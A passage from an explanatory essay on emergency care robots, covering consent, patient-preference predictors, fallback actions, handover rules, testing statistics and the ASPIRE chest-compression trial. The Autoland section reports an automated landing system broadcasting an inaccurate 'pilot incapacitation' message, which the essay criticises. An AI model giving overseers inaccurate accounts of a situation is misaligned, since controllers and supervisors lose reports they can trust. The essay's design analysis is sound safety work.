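| Predictor says "accept" | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the robot followed the predictor, it would respect the wishes of 70 people who didn't want compressions, but it would withhold compressions from 270 people who wanted them. In total, it would act as 700 residents wished. A robot that assumed everyone wanted compressions would act as 900 wished.

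Only 21% of the predictor's "refuse" answers are correct in this example. The predictor would need an accuracy above 90% for a "refuse" answer to be more likely right than wrong.

The original proposals are mainly for decisions where no option is medically best, such as whether to accept a worse quality of life in order to live longer, so this criticism of them isn't fair. Patients may be more evenly divided about these decisions, which gives a predictor more to add. There may also be time for a family to discuss the prediction.

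The most promising suggestion for a care company comes from Ballantyne and Style, whom Earp and colleagues cite. A predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to correct while she still has capacity. If the software predicts that a resident would refuse chest compressions, a nurse could raise the subject with her. She might say that the prediction is wrong, and her own answer would then replace it.

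Such prompting could be useful because people rarely write down their wishes unprompted. Since 1990, American law has required that patients be told about advance directives, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) point out in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* But according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people still don't make one, and those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises.

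### Why accuracy does not settle authority

Even a predictor that was right 95% of the time would not have the authority to decide for a patient. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes two parts of substituted judgment, a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should follow that decision. A predictor answers only the factual question, and neither part determines who should make the decision for the patient.

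Suppose a resident has appointed her daughter to decide for her, but the daughter correctly guesses her choices only 60% of the time, while a neighbour does so 80% of the time. The daughter still has the authority because her mother gave it to her. Her mother might even have known that the neighbour was the better judge, but wanted the decision to stay in the family. The 2006 review suggests studying whether relying on surrogates has benefits that don't depend on accuracy.

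The daughter would be sensible to look at a good prediction before deciding, and a doctor might challenge her if she ignored it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* similarly recommends that predictions be only one of the factors in a decision.

A company that predicts its own residents' wishes has a conflict of interest. It may save money if a resident declines treatment, or avoid bad publicity if its robot never breaks a rib. Its choice of training data could bias the predictions in its favor even if nobody intends to cheat. A daughter chosen to make decisions for her mother may have bad motives too, but her mother could take them into account when choosing her.

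Predictions could also cause legal trouble for the company. Predicting that a resident would refuse might count as a reason to believe that she would, which would defeat the American exception even if most such predictions are wrong. Predicting that she would agree would help much less, because the 2017 draft already lets a rescuer act if he knows nothing about her wishes. Until predictors are much better, the company has good reason to use them to start conversations with residents and to keep them out of the robot's emergency decisions.

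### Who holds the emergency exception when a machine acts

The exception protects an actor who has a certain purpose and certain reasonable beliefs. The purpose and beliefs are the paramedic's when a paramedic gives chest compressions, but it is unclear whose they are when a robot does.

There is little research on this question. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers, 15 of which raised consent or autonomy. Lim and colleagues found most of the ethical discussion superficial, with too little attention to urgency. The question has at least four possible answers.

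On one view, only a human who is present or connected remotely may decide to touch someone without her consent, though a robot may carry out the decision. The power to make that decision is serious, and the law gave it to people who can see her, notice that something doesn't fit, and answer for their decision afterwards.

Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, defend a similar position for surgery, though they don't discuss the emergency exception. They want a surgeon to be able to stop or override the robot at all times and to remain accountable for the operation, at least for now. In one of their fictional cases, a robot operating without a surgeon's supervision misses a treatable tumour next to where it is working. The patient finds out six months later, when the tumour is much larger.

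They then imagine that the robot detects the tumour but isn't certain what to do. It could cut the tumour out, tell the surgeon or ignore it. Jones and Bramstedt want developers to give robots a way to report such uncertainty to the surgeon. This also fits the law of consent. The patient agreed to a different operation, and if the tumour can wait until she wakes up, the emergency exception doesn't cover removing it. (Both authors have ties to the drug company Roche. Jones is a paid member of its ethics advisory group, and Bramstedt is an employee and shareholder.)

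An operation normally has an assigned surgeon, whereas the care robot's operator hasn't answered. But the robot can call an ambulance, and call handlers often talk bystanders through chest compressions. If the robot describes what it has found and the handler tells it to start, a human has made the decision. This makes the first view more practical than it seems, although that view leaves the resident without help if the phone line is down.

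One option is to judge the deployer at the time of deployment. The company's managers have purposes and beliefs, chose the conditions under which the robot acts, and had months to study the test results. Their belief that compressions are necessary under those conditions could be better founded than a frightened passer-by's. Public defibrillators already work much like this, since their designers decided in advance which heart rhythms the machine should shock.

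But the exception concerns a particular person at a particular moment. When the managers approved the software in March, they couldn't have known that a stranger would object in October, or whether anyone could reach the resident's relatives that afternoon. This view therefore works best for machines that act only under very narrow conditions.

If courts do adopt it, they should expect more of the company than of a passer-by. Lim and colleagues note that ethics and law hold people less accountable when they act under pressure and uncertainty. That excuse is weaker for the company, because managers who write emergency rules in advance have time to consult a doctor.

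A court could judge the robot's conduct by asking what a reasonable person in its position would have believed and done. Chest compressions do the resident the same good or harm whether a person or a robot performs them. The company could rely on the exception if the robot acted as that reasonable person would have, and the court wouldn't need to decide whether machines have beliefs. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott has argued for judging AI systems by objective standards of this general kind, as have the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin.

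American law takes a related approach to traps. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire at intruders in an empty farmhouse. The couple couldn't lawfully have shot a petty thief in person, so they couldn't use a device to do it. By the same reasoning, a device might be allowed to do what its owner could lawfully have done in person.

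"The robot's position" is hard to define. If the imaginary person knows only what the sensors recorded, a company can strengthen its legal case by fitting worse sensors. It would be fairer to imagine a person in the kitchen with ordinary sight and hearing who also knows everything in the robot's records. The company then couldn't excuse the robot's action by saying that its sensors missed something a human carer would have noticed.

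No machine may rely on its own prediction of someone's wishes until a statute says so. Every exception to consent takes a protection away from someone who can't object at the time. Judges developed this exception for human rescuers, and they would be extending it to machines after the event, in a lawsuit between two parties. A legislature could instead hear from doctors and disabled people, list the permitted acts and require companies to keep records. American states have passed statutes to protect people who use public defibrillators, so they could do something similar for robots. Jones and Bramstedt list many questions about surgical robots that neither legislation nor case law has answered, including who would be liable for a robot's errors if it had legal personhood.

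But legislation can take years. In the meantime, a cautious company would program its robots to stand still, and some residents whom a robot could have saved would die.

The table shows whether the exception would protect the company in four versions of the kitchen case:

| What happens | Human only | Deployer | Conduct | Statute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her heart has stopped and nobody answers. A well-tested robot does compressions correctly. | No | Yes | Yes | No |
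| The same, but the ambulance call handler tells the robot to start. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguably, if the robot is only the handler's tool |
| The robot did well in tests, but today a sensor fails. It does compressions on a woman who is visibly breathing. | No | Yes | No | No |
| The company never tested the robot properly, but it does what a careful person would have done. | No | No | Yes | No |

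The conduct view is most sensible in the third case, because the resident shouldn't lose her claim for broken ribs just because the robot worked well in the laboratory. It is less comfortable in the fourth case, where it lets a careless company benefit from luck, but that is tolerable if a regulator can punish the company for skipping the tests. Courts haven't chosen between these views, so a company would be wise to have its robot ask a person to decide whenever one can answer quickly enough.

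### How well models judge instructions

Under the conduct view, the company depends on the robot judging well. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested part of this judgement in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They created the ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how well AI models recognise when an instruction is undesirable in a given situation.

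Many of the questions are based on ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model generated a hazard to add, such as a small child next to the robot, and another edited the picture to include it. The first model then wrote instructions for the new scene, some harmless and some not. Other questions come from hospital reports of injuries. The collection contains about 2.9 million actions or instructions. The evaluation set has 2,273 of these and 1,140 human labels.

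The team also tested "constitutions", which are plain-language rules that the model reads before it answers. Software wrote many of these rules from the same generated scenes, then amended them to add nuance. Amending raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3%, higher than with the human-written constitutions or with no constitution.

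Even the best result differed from people's judgments about one time in six. Newer models would probably do better, since the team generated the scenes with Gemini 1.5 Pro and models have improved a great deal since then. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because rules have to fit local law and culture. Emergency rules, for example, differ even between American states.

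A high score on this benchmark would still be weak evidence that a machine can judge consent. In one question, a child is watching a recycling robot, which is told to ignore the child and crush the trash. That is a bad idea whoever gives the instruction. But "wash his hair" is fine when the old man asks for it, and wrong when a nurse orders it while he shakes his head. A test of consent would need to keep the scene and the words the same while changing who speaks and how the affected person responds.

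## Limiting the action and handing control back

Suppose the care robot is giving the resident chest compressions when its camera fails. If it stops moving immediately, it may stop at the bottom of a compression, holding her chest down so that her heart can't refill. It would be much safer for the robot to lift its hands off her chest and ask the stranger to take over.

A machine's fallback action is what it does when it has no usable instruction or can no longer follow one safely. The designer has to choose this action beforehand, because nobody will have time to work it out when it is needed.

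### Why stopping is not always safe

A ventilator breathes for a patient who can't. If it stops, a patient with damaged lungs may run short of oxygen within a minute or two.

A surgical robot holding a bleeding vessel could stop in at least three ways. If the software cuts the power, the grip may open and let the vessel bleed. If the arm locks in position, the patient's breathing moves the tissue against it and could tear the vessel. The arm could also keep a steady, gentle grip until the surgeon applies a clamp, which is probably best but requires power and a working force sensor.

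A car that stops in a live motorway lane is in danger from the traffic behind it.

In all of these cases, the machine was doing a job that something or someone has to continue. Designers have four main fallbacks:

| Fallback | What speaks for it | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | It is simple, predictable and easy to test | The person needs the machine to keep working, or is moving against it |
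| Return to manual control | A human can notice things that the machine missed | Nobody is there, or the person there isn't ready |
| Continue at the last safe setting | Treatment doesn't stop while help is on its way | The patient's condition changes, or the setting was already wrong |
| Finish to a safe point | It avoids leaving a job dangerously half done | The fault makes further movement dangerous, or the safe point is too far away |

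### Choosing the fallback before deployment

The right fallback can change within a single task. A robot washing a resident's hair can just turn off the water, but if it is holding her head over the basin, it has to support her until she sits up. So the designer should divide each task into stages and work out what would happen in each if the robot froze, let go or carried on.

The fallback also has to keep the person safe for long enough:

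time the fallback is safe ≥ time to notice + time to arrive + time to understand + time to act

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nurse takes 20 seconds to notice a ventilator alarm, 60 to reach the bed, 30 to understand the problem and 20 to attach a hand-operated breathing bag, for a total of 130 seconds. If the patient can safely go only 60 seconds without a breath, the ventilator can't stop and wait for the nurse. It has to continue at a preset rate, and the hospital needs a backup in case it can't continue.

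The company should use slow response times in this sum, such as the slowest one in a hundred, instead of the average. It also needs a second fallback, since the fault may disable the first.

### Closed-loop medical devices

A physiologic closed-loop device measures something in the patient's body and adjusts treatment automatically. Examples include insulin systems, and anaesthesia machines that change the dose in response to brain activity. The main American guidance, the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), isn't binding. It relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for such controllers. Its definition of a fallback mode comes from that standard and means the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally.

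The guidance recommends that a device in fallback mode not interfere with a user who is trying to take over treatment safely. Designers should consider how fast that user can react, what training she needs, and whether she has access to the necessary controls. They should also check that users can do what the fallback requires of them.

In the FDA's example, a sensor comes loose from a device that is delivering a drug. The device alerts the user and switches to open-loop mode, in which it continues to deliver the drug at a predetermined level but no longer adjusts the dose to the patient. It should also display:

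- how much drug it gave in automatic mode
- the history of the patient's vital signs
- why it changed mode
- how to fix the problem

If the user later turns automatic mode back on, the device should ask what treatment she gave in the meantime. Otherwise it could repeat a dose that is already in the patient's body.

The word "predetermined" matters because the pump's last setting may be based on a bad reading. Suppose a failing glucose sensor reads far too high, so the pump increases the insulin, and then the sensor stops working. If the pump continued at its last setting, it would keep giving too much insulin. Returning to a background rate that a clinician chose earlier is safer.

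The FDA also recommends considering limits that apply whatever the algorithm calculates, such as a maximum dose, a maximum total over time and a maximum rate of change. For instance, a machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, about the level in ordinary air.

A device can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If a patient's lungs are getting worse, an automatic ventilator can keep her blood oxygen normal by supplying more and more oxygen, so the oxygen alarm stays silent. When the ventilator reaches its maximum, the nurse suddenly takes over a patient who has been deteriorating for hours. The FDA therefore recommends that devices show how much treatment they are giving and warn users as they approach their limits.

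Surgeons need similar information. Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University, in a commentary accompanying *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), argues that members of human–robot teams need to share awareness of the situation and communicate their intentions clearly. He also wants models of the individual patient to keep the robot's actions within protective boundaries. A surgeon who knows which vessel the robot is holding, and why, can take over much faster.

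### Takeover requests in cars

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The driver can look away from the road but must be able to take over. While the system is active, it is "in primary control of the vehicle", according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

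When the system needs the driver, it follows a fixed order:

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning, adds a sound or vibration, and turns off any film on the dashboard screen, but keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, with vibration unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver hasn't responded, begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, turns on the hazard lights and slows down |
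| At standstill | Switches the system off, leaves the hazard lights on and stays put until someone drives the car manually |

The manoeuvre should end in the least risky place the car can reach, which might be the hard shoulder or just its own lane. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately.

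At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², normally the most the regulation allows in this manoeuvre, takes another 160 metres or so. A car that didn't slow down during the request would therefore need over half a kilometre to stop. Before a planned motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver ignores it.

The regulation is also meant to prevent the car from handing control to a driver who isn't ready. The car has to keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking and head movement, from the last 30 seconds. If it can't confirm this, it warns her and, within 15 seconds, asks her to take over. It also asks her to take over if she unbuckles her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second.

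The driver can take back control during a takeover request by holding the wheel, if the car confirms that she is paying attention. She can also take control by steering hard enough for long enough, a requirement that prevents an accidental bump of the knee from turning the system off. The car may weaken or ignore her input only when it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists several amendments that governments and industry bodies proposed in 2025, so a designer should check the current text before relying on these times. The same sequence, in which the car requests a handover, escalates the request, and then makes itself safe, would suit many other machines.

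### Autoland and automatic recovery

Garmin's Autoland can take over a small aircraft when the pilot stops responding. According to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, the system finds an airport, flies there, lands, and tells the passengers how to get out safely. The aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so continuing to a safe point is the only one of the four fallbacks that works without a pilot.

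Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said in a statement quoted by The Air Current that the emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically because cabin pressure had fallen too low. The system flew the plane to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, broadcasting its position and the words "pilot incapacitation". It also announced that it was 19 minutes from the runway, according to БНТ Новини's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, a Bulgarian television report.

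AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) also reports that the pilots were not incapacitated. They had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system in control. The operator said the pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong. The title of AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* is slightly misleading, because by the operator's account the system turned itself on and the crew decided not to turn it off.

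This account comes from the pilots' employer, so it isn't independent. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the Federal Aviation Administration said only that the pilot lost communication with air traffic control and that an onboard system "was activated".

Low cabin pressure is a good reason for Autoland to take over, because it can make pilots confused or unconscious within minutes, and they may not notice their own confusion. But it is weak evidence that these pilots had passed out, since a pilot wearing an oxygen mask can be fine. The false message did no obvious harm because the pilots could still take back control, but controllers who couldn't reach them had only that message to rely on. Autoland could have sent "Automatic landing, cabin pressure lost, pilots' condition unknown" instead, which would have been accurate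 and just as urgent.

Pilots sometimes become incapacitated. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that a passenger landed a King Air C90A after the pilot had a fatal cardiac arrest. In the Epic E1000 AX, which American regulators certified with Autoland in September 2026, passengers can start the system from several places in the cabin (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*). A passenger normally has no authority over the flight, but as with an emergency stop button, a mistaken press usually does little harm. More than 2,500 aircraft now have Autoland (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*), so real emergencies should gradually provide better evidence about it.

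American F-16 fighter jets have a system that takes control for a few seconds when it predicts that the jet is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up and then gives control back to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn. The system doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is unconscious or just distracted, because the same maneuver helps in both cases.

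### Rules for an act that nobody instructed

Three rules should limit what a machine does on its own in an emergency:

1. **Use the smallest sufficient action.** If asking the stranger to move a chair clears a path, the robot shouldn't push past. "Sufficient" matters as much as "smallest", though. Pressing gently on the chest of someone in cardiac arrest is a smaller intrusion than pressing hard, but it doesn't move enough blood.
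2. **Prefer actions that someone can undo.** The robot can unlock the front door and lock it again later, so it needs little evidence before unlocking it. It can't undo a broken rib.
3. **End the action when the danger ends, or when someone with authority takes over.** If the resident starts breathing normally, the compressions have to stop. The robot can't continue to search her handbag just because it had a good reason to open it.

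The third rule needs an exception for half-finished acts. If the robot is supporting the resident's head when an ambulance arrives, the crew's authority begins at once, but the robot should keep its hand there until a crew member has hold of her.

The designer should also give each permitted action a hard limit, as the FDA recommends for doses. Resuscitation guidelines call for pressing an adult's chest down by 5 to 6 centimetres, 100 to 120 times a minute. The robot's motors should be unable to push much deeper or faster than that, even if the software commands it.

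### The care robot's sequence

In the following sequence, the resident isn't breathing and the stranger has just said "Don't touch her." The times are examples, and a company would have to set its own by testing.

| Time | What the robot does | What would change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Drops its other tasks, says her name, calls an ambulance and the remote operator, and unlocks the front door | She answers, so it asks her what she wants |
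| 5 s | Asks the stranger, "Is there a live cable?" and looks for one | It finds one or can't rule it out, so it keeps its arms away and asks the stranger to turn off the power |
| 15 s | Asks whether she has refused treatment, says her name again and taps her shoulder | She responds |
| 20 s | Watches and listens for breathing for up to ten seconds | She is breathing normally, so it keeps watching her and asks the ambulance call handler whether to roll her over |
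| 30 s | Tells the call handler what it has found, and tells the stranger that it is about to press on her chest | The stranger holds up a signed refusal of resuscitation |
| 45 s | Starts compressions on the call handler's instruction | She breathes or moves, or the call handler says stop |
| 3 min | Briefs the operator, who has just answered, without pausing the compressions | The operator notices a mistake |
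| 8 min | Keeps going until a member of the ambulance crew is beside her and says "I'll take over", then lifts its hands and backs away | The crew tells it to continue while they prepare their equipment |
| 8 min 10 s | Gives the crew a short report | They ask for more detail |

The robot needs a deadline, such as 60 seconds, for the call handler to answer. If the handler doesn't answer by then, the robot starts by itself or, if local law forbids that, coaches the stranger to do it.

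The robot could tell the crew, "I found her at 2:02. She wasn't breathing normally. I started compressions 45 seconds later and paused once, for four seconds. This person told me not to touch her. I haven't seen a written refusal." This report takes about 15 seconds to say. It leaves out the robot's guesses about what happened because the crew might mistake them for observations.

The stranger might also offer to take over before the ambulance comes. The robot should usually agree, since many people would rather have a human do this, but it should stay close. If the stranger hasn't started within five seconds or so, the robot should resume.

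Afterwards, the robot shouldn't touch anyone else until a member of staff has checked it. The car rules similarly bar a driver from reactivating the system after a minimum-risk manoeuvre until she has restarted the engine.

### Handing over to someone unprepared

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at night with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. They never worked out what was happening, and all 228 people on board died.

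Returning to manual control was a reasonable fallback in principle because the cockpit had trained pilots. But a machine usually hands back control when conditions are bad, so the human gets the hardest part of the job with the least time to prepare. The FDA warns that people who supervise automation tend to check it less often, lose track of what it is doing, and gradually lose the skill to do the job themselves.

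Pilots reduce one risk of handing over control by announcing every exchange. One says "you have control", the other answers "I have control", and the first lets go only after hearing the answer. A care robot can do the same with a remote operator. When the operator comes on the line, the robot should say what it is doing and keep doing it until the operator confirms, because an operator who has just joined doesn't yet know which house is on the screen.

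The company also needs to have its operators practice taking over a robot. If they do it only twice a year, they will be slow and clumsy when it matters.

### Ignored alarms

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds in the cockpit of Flight 447, and neither pilot mentioned it. People under stress can miss even a loud alarm, and people who hear false alarms all day learn to ignore them.

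If a care robot calls the operator every time a resident naps in an odd position, the operator will answer the real emergency more slowly. The company should cut out the false alarms instead of making the alarm louder, and make each remaining alarm show what the operator needs to do, such as "Resident not breathing. Confirm compressions?" If nobody responds, the robot should contact someone else and go to its next fallback, because the operator may not be there to hear a repeated alarm.

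### When the machine thinks nobody is there

The King Air's software misjudged its pilots' condition but left them able to take over. A worse design would have locked the controls in case an unconscious pilot slumped against them. That danger is real, so some resistance to accidental input is sensible. But the machine will sometimes misjudge whether a person is awake, and the person then needs a way to show otherwise and take control.

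Under the car regulation, a driver can still take control if the camera system wrongly classifies her as inattentive, though it is harder. Holding the wheel may not be enough, but she can steer past the threshold.

Suppose a care robot has classed a resident as unresponsive and started chest compressions, and she pushes its arm. If its software treats the push as a disturbance, the robot will press harder to stay on course. It should instead lift its hands and check her breathing again, because an unresponsive person doesn't normally push. Compressions occasionally move enough blood to make someone stir while her heart is still not beating, so the robot may have to resume after a few seconds.

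The same goes for anyone else who grabs the robot's arm or presses its stop button. The button should work at a level below the software that made the mistake and trigger the safe release for that stage of the task, so that the arms lift off her chest before they stop.

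## Testing the system, recording its actions and assigning responsibility

Before the care robot goes into a house, someone has to decide whether its time limits, force limits and stop button work well enough. That person or group might be a regulator, a hospital's purchasing committee or the manager of the care company. Developers tend to offer approvers a video and a success rate, but approvers need much more evidence than that.

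### Two kinds of error

The robot weighs the harm of acting wrongly against the harm of failing to act. Testers can measure how often it makes each mistake:

- **Wrongful-action rate:** of the cases in which the robot should hold back, the share in which it acts anyway, such as by pressing on the chest of someone who is asleep or has validly refused resuscitation.
- **Missed-action rate:** of the cases in which it should act, the share in which it doesn't, such as by standing by when someone's heart has stopped.

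The approver needs both because a robot that never moves would have high overall accuracy if most residents in the test were only asleep.

Wrongful actions have many more chances to happen than missed ones. If the robot comes across a resident lying down or slumped in a chair ten times a day, and decides each time whether she needs chest compressions, it makes 3,650 decisions a year. At a wrongful-action rate of 1 in 1,000, it would give unneeded compressions three or four times a year, in a house that might go years without a cardiac arrest. The approver should therefore ask how many wrongful actions to expect per year of use, as well as per decision.

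The acceptable rates of wrongful and missed actions depend on the action. *Part 7*, the American Heart Association's 2025 guideline on adult basic life support, describes the risk of injury from chest compressions as low for people who aren't in cardiac arrest. This is a reason to tolerate more wrongful compressions than missed ones, but the evidence comes from human rescuers, and a robot with poor force control could cause more harm.

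Testers should also time the robot and count an action that comes too late as a missed one. In a Dutch study that the guideline cites, each minute of delay before the first defibrillator shock was associated with a 6% lower probability of surviving to leave hospital.

### How many trials are enough

If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. A company that wants to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 needs enough trials that a robot with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

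0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 error-free trials therefore support the claim at 95% confidence. If the robot makes one error, the company needs about 4,700 trials in total. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/n after n trials without an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives this rule for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

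| Trials without an error | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

SRT-H's eight successes on eight pig gallbladders belong in the first row. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a simple formula for early studies with no bad events, partly because it lets researchers choose a different confidence level. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate after eight trials with no failures is 44%.

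The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand runs on one mannequin in one room are weak evidence of how the robot would handle a woman in a thick dressing gown who has fallen behind a table. Testers can get realistic trials cheaply by running the software in the background while human carers make the decisions, and recording what it would have done. Ten houses with ten decisions a day each would provide 3,000 decisions in a month, although many would involve the same residents. This method can measure how often the software would act wrongly. Real cardiac arrests are too rare for it to measure how often the software would fail to act when it should, so testers also need actors, mannequins and recordings of past emergencies.

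The company should also fix the number of trials in advance and report every run. A robot with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-trial test. If the company quietly runs the test 20 times, the chance that the robot passes at least once is 64%.

Even if testers honestly report no errors, that result depends on how hard they looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because nobody detected any harm, and says to consider how thorough the search was, how long it lasted and how many patients took part. In a trial of the care robot, a doctor would have to check for cracked ribs, and somebody would have to ask the residents whether they minded being touched.

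### The ASPIRE trial of mechanical chest compression

A machine can do exactly what its designers intended without helping patients. *AutoPulse Assisted Prehospital International Resuscitation Trial (ASPIRE)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, reports that chest compressions are tiring and that trained paramedics in laboratory studies quickly began pressing less deeply and more slowly without noticing. The AutoPulse, a portable device that squeezes the chest with a wide band, doesn't get tired. It also produced more blood flow to vital organs than manual compressions did, so most people would have expected it to save lives.

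*Manual chest compression vs use of an automated chest compression device* (2006) reports what happened when ambulance crews in the United States and Canada tried it. The trial randomly assigned groups of patients to standard care with the device (554 people) or with manual compressions (517 people). The main analysis covered the 767 patients whose cardiac arrest had presumably started in the heart and had happened before the crew arrived:

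| Outcome | Manual | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Alive four hours after the emergency call | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| Survived to leave hospital | 9.9% | 5.8% |
| Left hospital with brain function good enough for independent life | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The first sites began enrolling patients in July 2004, and all of them stopped on 31 March 2005, after the first planned check of the results. According to Patient Care Online's *Mixed Message for Automated vs. Manual CPR*, the independent monitoring board recommended stopping because the automated CPR device hadn't improved survival at four hours and might be causing harm later.

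The difference in survival to hospital discharge could be due to chance (P = 0.06), but the difference in brain function is harder to attribute to chance (P = 0.006), though trials that stop early tend to exaggerate differences. The American Heart Association mentions a delayed first shock as a possible explanation. It also describes four-hour survival as lower with the device, which doesn't match the figures in the trial's abstract.

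An approver who saw only the four-hour figures would have thought the device was slightly better. Patient Care Online also describes a companion study in which the device performed better, so a company could have quoted that study.

Later trials of mechanical CPR devices raised less concern about harm but gave no stronger evidence of benefit. In *Mechanical CPR Devices*, a draft review for an international resuscitation committee, Pocock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found 11 trials. The three largest, with 4,471, 4,231 and 2,589 patients, showed no clear benefit or harm. In a trial of only 133 patients, three times as many survived with the device, but the plausible range ran from almost no difference to nearly nine times as many. Pocock and colleagues thought the trials differed too much to combine their results.

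The early results of two trials were misleading in opposite ways. *Advanced and Invasive Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Techniques* explains that in CIRC, a trial of 4,231 patients, fewer patients treated with the device were alive after 24 hours, but the gap closed during their hospital stay. In ASPIRE, the two groups looked similar at first but differed later.

Current guidelines advise against routine use of automated chest compression devices. The American Heart Association allows them where manual compressions would be difficult or dangerous, such as during transport. Berg (2025) gives similar international advice in *Executive Summary 2025 COSTR*, and *Automated Chest Compression Devices*, from Canada's Drug Agency, adds that the devices may increase harm.

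The care robot may still be useful. The trials compared a machine with trained crews, but in the kitchen the alternative to the robot is a stranger following instructions over the phone, or nobody. The approver should ask for a trial that compares the robot with those alternatives and follows patients until they leave hospital.

### Testing on people who can't consent

Nobody can ask an unconscious person to join a trial. In 1996, the FDA created what it called a "narrow exception" to informed consent for emergency research, in FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996). The current text is section 50.24 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*). An ethics committee can approve a trial under this rule only if all of these conditions hold:

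- The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need a trial to find out whether the new treatment is safe and effective.
- The patients can't consent because of their condition, treatment has to start before their legal representatives could consent, and there is no reasonable way to identify likely participants beforehand.
- Animal studies and other earlier evidence suggest that participants could benefit directly, and the risks are reasonable given their condition.
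- The researchers couldn't practicably do the trial without the exception.
- The researchers have worked out how long treatment can wait, and will use that time to try to reach a representative and, if feasible, ask for consent.

A doctor who isn't taking part in the trial must agree with the committee's findings. The researchers must consult the communities where the trial will happen, and publish its risks and expected benefits beforehand and its results afterwards. They must also have an independent committee monitor the data. If they can't reach a legal representative, they must try, where feasible, to contact another family member and ask whether they object. This gives relatives more say in research than courts have usually given them in emergency treatment.

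Community consultation isn't a vote, and the rule doesn't prescribe how to do it. Carlson (2018) noted that little was known about how practice differed within a single trial, and studied this in *Variations in the Application of Exception from Informed Consent*. People who dislike the plan can sometimes opt out. For example, the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Resuscitation Research Center* has offered a free bracelet or necklace to anyone who doesn't want to be enrolled in one of its trials, but this doesn't help people who never heard about the trial. A robot in a similar trial would have to look for the bracelet or necklace before touching anyone.

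If the committee can't approve a trial, it must explain why in writing, and the sponsor must pass the explanation to the FDA and to other committees reviewing much the same trial. This makes it harder for a sponsor to keep applying until a more lenient committee agrees.

The care company probably couldn't use the exception for its own residents, because it knows who they are and can ask for their consent when they move in. The rule better fits a visitor who collapses in the kitchen, or people in a railway station at night. Even in those cases, the company would have to explain why existing treatment, such as a passer-by using a public defibrillator, is unsatisfactory.

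### What an approver should ask for

The approver should ask the company for:

- both error rates for each action, with the number of trials and an account of every failure
- results from awkward cases, such as two people giving opposite orders, a medical card that belongs to someone else, or a resident who wakes up during compressions
- proof that the fallback action and stop button work when the camera, microphone or network fails
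- patient outcomes compared with what would have happened without the robot
- a limit on wrongful actions beyond which the company will switch the function off

The approver can also grant permission in stages. In the first year, the robot might only call for help, unlock the door and coach bystanders. That would already be useful, and it would show how often the robot mistakes a nap for an emergency before its errors can hurt anyone.

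### What the machine should record

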